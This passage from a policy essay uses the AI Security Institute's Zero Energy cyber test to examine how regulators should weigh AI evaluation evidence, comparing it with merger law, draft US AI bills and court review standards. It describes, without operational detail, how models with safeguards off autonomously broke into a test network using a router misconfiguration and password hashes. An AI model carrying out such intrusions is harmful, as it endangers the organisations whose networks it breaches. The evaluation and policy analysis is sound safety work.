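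- Does the result survive other reasonable choices? Shapiro's predicted harm in the AT&T case could disappear when one input changed.
- Which way does each simplification push the result? Warren-Boulton's linear demand kept his predicted price rise small, so it could not explain why he found one.
- Does independent evidence agree? H&R Block's own documents supported Warren-Boulton's model.
- Can an outsider repeat the test? The Dutch authority's critics had to rebuild its electricity model from a published description.

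The answers don't add up to a score. If a test measures the wrong thing, it doesn't help that other people can repeat it.

### Putting the questions to the Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test is a good case for applying the lessons from merger simulation, because the result is striking and the institute has been open about the test's faults. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 23 completed runs.

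The institute tested whether a model could find and exploit an attack path by itself, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to obtain the administrator's password hash for the research division's computers. A hash is a scrambled password that an intruder can often use in place of the real one. This test fits the fear that an AI model could take over a company's network without human help, but it fits other fears less well. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result is therefore poor evidence about what amateurs could do with a model's help. Because the safeguards were off, it is also better evidence about a stolen copy of the model than about the product the public can use.

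The most doubtful input is the models' accidental head start. An error in the router's set-up let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach the servers that control everyone's accounts without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. Nobody knows how many of the 23 runs would have succeeded without that error. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, because that older model failed every time, presumably with the same head start.

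The result clearly survives repetition, and it holds for two models. But all the runs were on one network. Suppose a model breaks into every one of n networks picked at random from some larger group. With 95 percent confidence, the share of the group it could break into is at least

0.05^(1/n)

For five networks, that is 55 percent. For one network it is 5 percent, however many times the model repeats the attack.

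A reasonable change to a test can greatly change the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to OpenAI figures reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The software on Zero Energy lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so a more up-to-date network might have been harder to break into.

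Zorz lists the other simplifications. The right-hand column gives their likely effect:

| Simplification | Does it overstate or understate the danger? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Overstates it for ordinary users of the public version |
| No security staff, human or AI | Overstates it |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects passwords, off | Probably overstates it |
| Success meant getting one password hash | Overstates it, if the harm at issue is theft or damage |
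| No real users and no leftover old systems | Understates it, because both give intruders ways in |
| No human guiding the model, and limited tools and budget | Understates it |
| Small network with no cloud services | Unclear |

A developer could use the first few rows to explain away the result, as Oracle's or AT&T's lawyers would have done. The lack of security staff probably matters most. In Irregular's tests of narrower skills, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting vulnerabilities. It was hardly any better at evasion, the skill Zero Energy tested least, with an average success rate of 52 percent compared with Sol's 51.

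Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The breach of Hugging Face in July is weaker evidence about Astra than it seems, because OpenAI says the model was not involved.

An outsider would find the test hard to repeat because only OpenAI can supply the version of its model without safeguards, and only the AI Security Institute has the network. Publishing the full network would let developers train their models on it, so it would be better to give other evaluators supervised access. The institute also expects to test other companies' models, which would at least show whether the network is unusually easy for OpenAI's.

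The result is strong evidence that the models can move through a fairly secure network on their own once they can reach its internal services, and good evidence of a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator can't infer from it what share of real companies the models could break into, whether anyone would notice, or how much damage would follow.

### Which further runs would help?

The institute already plans to separate getting in from taking over, which deals with the router. It could also turn on Credential Guard, install current updates and add a team watching for intruders. Testing these changes one at a time might miss how they interact, since a watchful team may do little against an intruder who is already inside but stop one who has to break in noisily. Running each of the 16 combinations of these four changes 12 times would cost about $32,000 in model use, at GPT-6.2 Astra's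 median cost of $168 per run. The defenders' wages would be far more, and Credential Guard may need different equipment because it did not work well with the institute's virtual machines.

After that, money would be better spent on new networks than on more runs. Four more networks would raise the figure from 5 to 55 percent if the model broke into all of them. They would have to be representative of a group the regulator cares about, such as hospitals.

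A regulator deciding about public release would need runs with the safeguards on and with people trying to get around them. A regulator worried about amateurs would need an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps them. Both would cost more than repeating the original test, but repeating it wouldn't show how well the safeguards hold up or how much amateurs gain.

### How good does the evidence have to be?

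That depends on what the regulator wants to do with it. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p. If the regulator acts and the model is harmless, the false alarm costs F. If it does nothing and the model is dangerous, the missed danger costs M. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed danger would cost $2 billion. An extra two weeks of testing costs $20 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than about 1 percent. A ban that costs $1 billion is worth imposing only if that chance is more than 33 percent. A rough test can therefore justify the extra testing without coming close to justifying the ban.

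The formula assumes that acting prevents the harm, but a ban prevents less of it if a competitor sells an equally capable model. The formula can also justify almost any action if M is large enough. With a possible loss of $20 billion, the threshold for the ban falls to about 5 percent. A regulator therefore needs evidence about the size of the harm as well as its probability.

OpenAI took precautions on weak evidence of this kind before it released Astra. The model did well enough on early tests that OpenAI could not "rule out" the Critical level of hacking ability. That standard is sensible for a company deciding how carefully to handle its own product, but it would be much too strict for bans, since there are many risks that nobody can rule out.

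The main AI safety bill before Congress has steps that roughly follow this logic. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could:

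- order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding
- suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days, on a "preliminary determination" that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk
- extend this for 90 days at a time, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The Zero Energy result would easily justify an extra assessment. It would probably not justify a suspension by itself, because it doesn't measure the risk of an incident of that size. The bill also allows an order that depends on whether specified safeguards are in place. An order that stopped OpenAI from offering the model without safeguards would match the evidence much better than a general ban, because the institute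 tested the model without them.

### Who should have to prove it?

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

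The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

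This closely resembles an American merger trial. The government brings the case, the company knows more about the product, and a generalist judge decides whom to believe. If the Zero Energy test were the main evidence, the company's expert would question the router, the missing defenders and Credential Guard, much as AT&T's side questioned Shapiro's inputs. If the judge could not decide between the experts, the model would stay on the market.

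Litigation is also slow compared with AI progress. The FTC needed eight months to stop Henkel's glue deal in court. In a similar period, AI models went from first completing the institute's weakly defended network to beating its hardest one. A court would presumably move faster in an emergency, but it would still need time to understand the tests.

Anthropic's June framework was stronger than the October draft. It called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026), and it mentioned licensing evaluators as something federal law might cover (Anthropic, 2026). The October draft lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants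 AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

There is a serious argument for making the government go to court. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic then blocked the models for everyone, and the Cato Institute complained that the administration had given no public explanation. A judge could have asked all six questions about whatever evidence the department had, while outsiders had no way to ask any of them.

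The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require the department to give the developer all the information behind an order. If the developer asked for a hearing, the department would have to show "adequate evidence", a term missing from the bill's list of definitions. In federal contracting, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. An agency can suspend a contractor temporarily on that basis, but must show that misconduct is more likely than not before imposing a longer ban. That standard would be reasonable for a 45-day order, but it seems low for one that the department can keep renewing.

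The weak point is that the Secretary of Commerce, who issued the order, either runs the hearing or chooses the officer who does. Courts cannot review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional claims. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that this process would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out another unexplained order on those grounds.

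Neither bill has become law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the Obernolte-Trahan bill as pending in a House committee. That month, sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that only a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing had a chance of passing before 2027. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports that another Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) also mentions a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act", a response to hacks by rogue models.

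American drug law instead puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse approval just because it has too little information. Under a rule like that, OpenAI would have had to explain the difference between Irregular's results and the institute's before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody can prove an AI model safe in the way a trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure. Kaur's calculations showed that even 100,000 clean answers are weak evidence about a very rare harm. If developers had to prove that a catastrophe won't happen, they could never release anything, and a regulator would end up granting exceptions by instinct.

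It makes more sense to assign each burden of proof to the side that can find out the answer. The regulator should have to show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to do something dangerous. One reproducible success is enough, even if the model failed at other tasks. The developer should then have to show that its safeguards work or that the success came from a flaw in the test, because it has the model and can run the missing tests for a few thousand dollars. The regulator should name those tests so that the developer can't pick easy ones. To impose a long ban, the regulator should also have to show how the capability would lead to serious harm.

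Merger law already puts some of the burden of proof on companies. High market shares create a presumption of harm that the companies must rebut, and in Europe they must also prove any cost savings they claim. In both merger control and AI regulation, the party with the burden may face a standard nobody has defined. Copenhagen Economics complained of this after the CK Telecoms judgment, and an AI developer told to show that its safeguards "work" could make the same complaint. The regulator would have to say in advance how often the safeguards may fail.

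### How courts review an agency's model

If Congress let an agency restrict AI models itself, judges would review the evidence only after the agency had decided, and they would apply a more lenient standard. Courts usually overturn an American agency's technical decision only if it was arbitrary or capricious, which is the standard in the FRONTIER Act. If a judge thought a model's prediction had a 40 percent chance of being right, the government would lose a merger trial with no other evidence, but it could win on review of an agency's decision if the agency had considered the important objections and answered them sensibly.

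The leading case is *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would release no radiation once sealed in permanent storage, although no such storage existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, holding that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". It helped the Commission that it had discussed the uncertainty openly and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation. The challenge came from an environmental group, and the Court deferred to an assumption that made nuclear power look safer. An AI regulator that wrongly cleared a model could expect the same deference.

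Courts defer to an agency's model only up to a point. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a general model of how gases spread through the air to classify the industrial chemical MDI as high-risk, even though MDI is a solid at room temperature. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency because it found no rational relationship between the model and the chemical's known behaviour.

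Most faults in the Zero Energy test are much less serious than this, since the test still uses a network, even though it has no guards. A closer parallel is Murray and colleagues' use of hacking scores for steps that involve deceiving people. An agency that restricted a model based on those steps, against the researchers' own advice, would struggle to defend its decision in court.

The Supreme Court changed part of this law in *Loper Bright* (2024), when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. It left deference on facts and policy in place. Judges would therefore decide for themselves what "imminent" means in an AI law, but would still defer to the agency on whether a model can break into a network. In *Seven County* (2025), a case about a Utah railway, the court cited *Baltimore Gas* and again told judges to defer to agencies' scientific predictions.

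The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a case that resembles a dispute over sensitivity analysis. The EPA had calculated how much 23 states should cut the pollution that drifts into neighbouring states. Commenters asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and court orders later removed about half of them. The justices voted five to four to put the plan on hold because the agency had probably not answered the question adequately. The agency might have had a good answer, but it needed to put that answer in the record.

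A regulator under this kind of review would therefore answer the six questions in writing before it acts. That suits the technical staff who run AI tests better than cross-examination does. But the developer loses the chance to have someone independent decide whether the agency is right, and after the order of June 2026 it is easy to see why Anthropic wanted that chance. As a compromise, the reviewing body could defer to the agency on test results that outsiders can reproduce, but look more closely at the steps from the test to the harm, where the agency has no special knowledge.

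### Should a regulator wait for better evidence?

Twenty researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that AI rules should rest on evidence and help produce more of it. They proposed encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

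Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that evidence is valuable, but argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that nobody has studied. AI companies do much of the research and control access to the models, so they influence which risks get studied. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research as a way to delay regulation. The paper therefore recommends that the first AI rules make evidence available, for example by requiring companies to register their models and keep records about them.

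The two papers recommend many of the same rules and differ mostly on what to do while evidence is missing. Casper and his co-authors would not accept missing evidence as a reason for inaction when companies hold that evidence. But a government that acts on expert worry alone will sometimes be wrong. The panel that forecast the results of the laboratory trial of novices greatly overestimated how much AI would help them, so a strict rule based on that forecast would have looked mistaken, at least for the models of mid-2025.

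The cyber evidence erred in the other direction. In the spring of 2026 there was good evidence that AI models could beat only weakly defended networks, but that conclusion was out of date by November. Because evidence can err in either direction, it helps to choose actions that expire. A 90-day restriction that lapses unless the agency makes a new finding does less harm if it is mistaken than a permanent ban, and it gives the agency a reason to run the missing tests.

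Merger agencies also act on incomplete evidence. They enforced the law for decades before anyone compared 101 merger predictions with what happened. Their mistakes were tolerable because wrongly allowing a merger raises the price of a product such as syrup. The worst mistake with AI would do much more harm, which supports acting earlier, but an overly cautious rule could also delay many more harmless products.

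### Error bars, advance plans and keeping score

Some improvements would help whichever side is right. Evan Miller of Anthropic proposed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that evaluators treat a test's questions as a sample from a larger set and report the resulting uncertainty. Related questions need particular care. Suppose a model gets 60 percent on a test of 200 questions, which come in 20 groups of ten on the same topic. If the questions were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 53 to 67 percent. But a model that gets one question in a group right will often get the others right too. The effective number of questions is

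200 / (1 + (10 − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation within a group. If r is 0.5, the test is worth only about 36 independent questions, and the interval widens to between 44 and 76 percent. Miller found that on some popular benchmarks the correct standard errors were more than three times the naive ones. Repeated attacks on a single network are an extreme case of the same problem.

Error bars don't prevent an evaluator from choosing the most convenient analysis after seeing the results. Medical researchers guard against this by registering their plans in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that among large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit before registration became standard in 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Treatments and trial methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole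 drop, but it very likely explains some of it.

An AI evaluator could register the tasks, the budget, the number of attempts and the score that would trigger each response. Anthropic had announced a threshold at a doubling of its rate of progress, but people could still argue about whether 1.97 was "not yet" two. A registered measure, with a rule for what to do when the interval includes the threshold, would have left less room for argument. The FRONTIER Act would go a small way towards this by requiring evaluators to submit their benchmarks and methods to get a licence. Testers should still be free to explore, since some of the most alarming behaviour turns up when nobody planned to look for it, but they would have to label those findings as unplanned.

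Regulators could also record predictions and check them. After the Zero Energy results, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted by Constantin). Suppose one forecaster had given a 20 percent chance that a model would break in by the end of 2026, and another had given 70 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A break-in counts as 1, so the forecasters would score 0.64 and 0.09, and lower is better. One score proves little, but after fifty tests a regulator would know whose forecasts to trust, which merger authorities never learned about their experts.

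The FRONTIER Act has a cruder version of this check. An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out not to be adequately safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. A Brier score would penalize both missed problems and false alarms, but the bill has no matching penalty for false alarms, so a cautious evaluator would have good reason to warn about everything.
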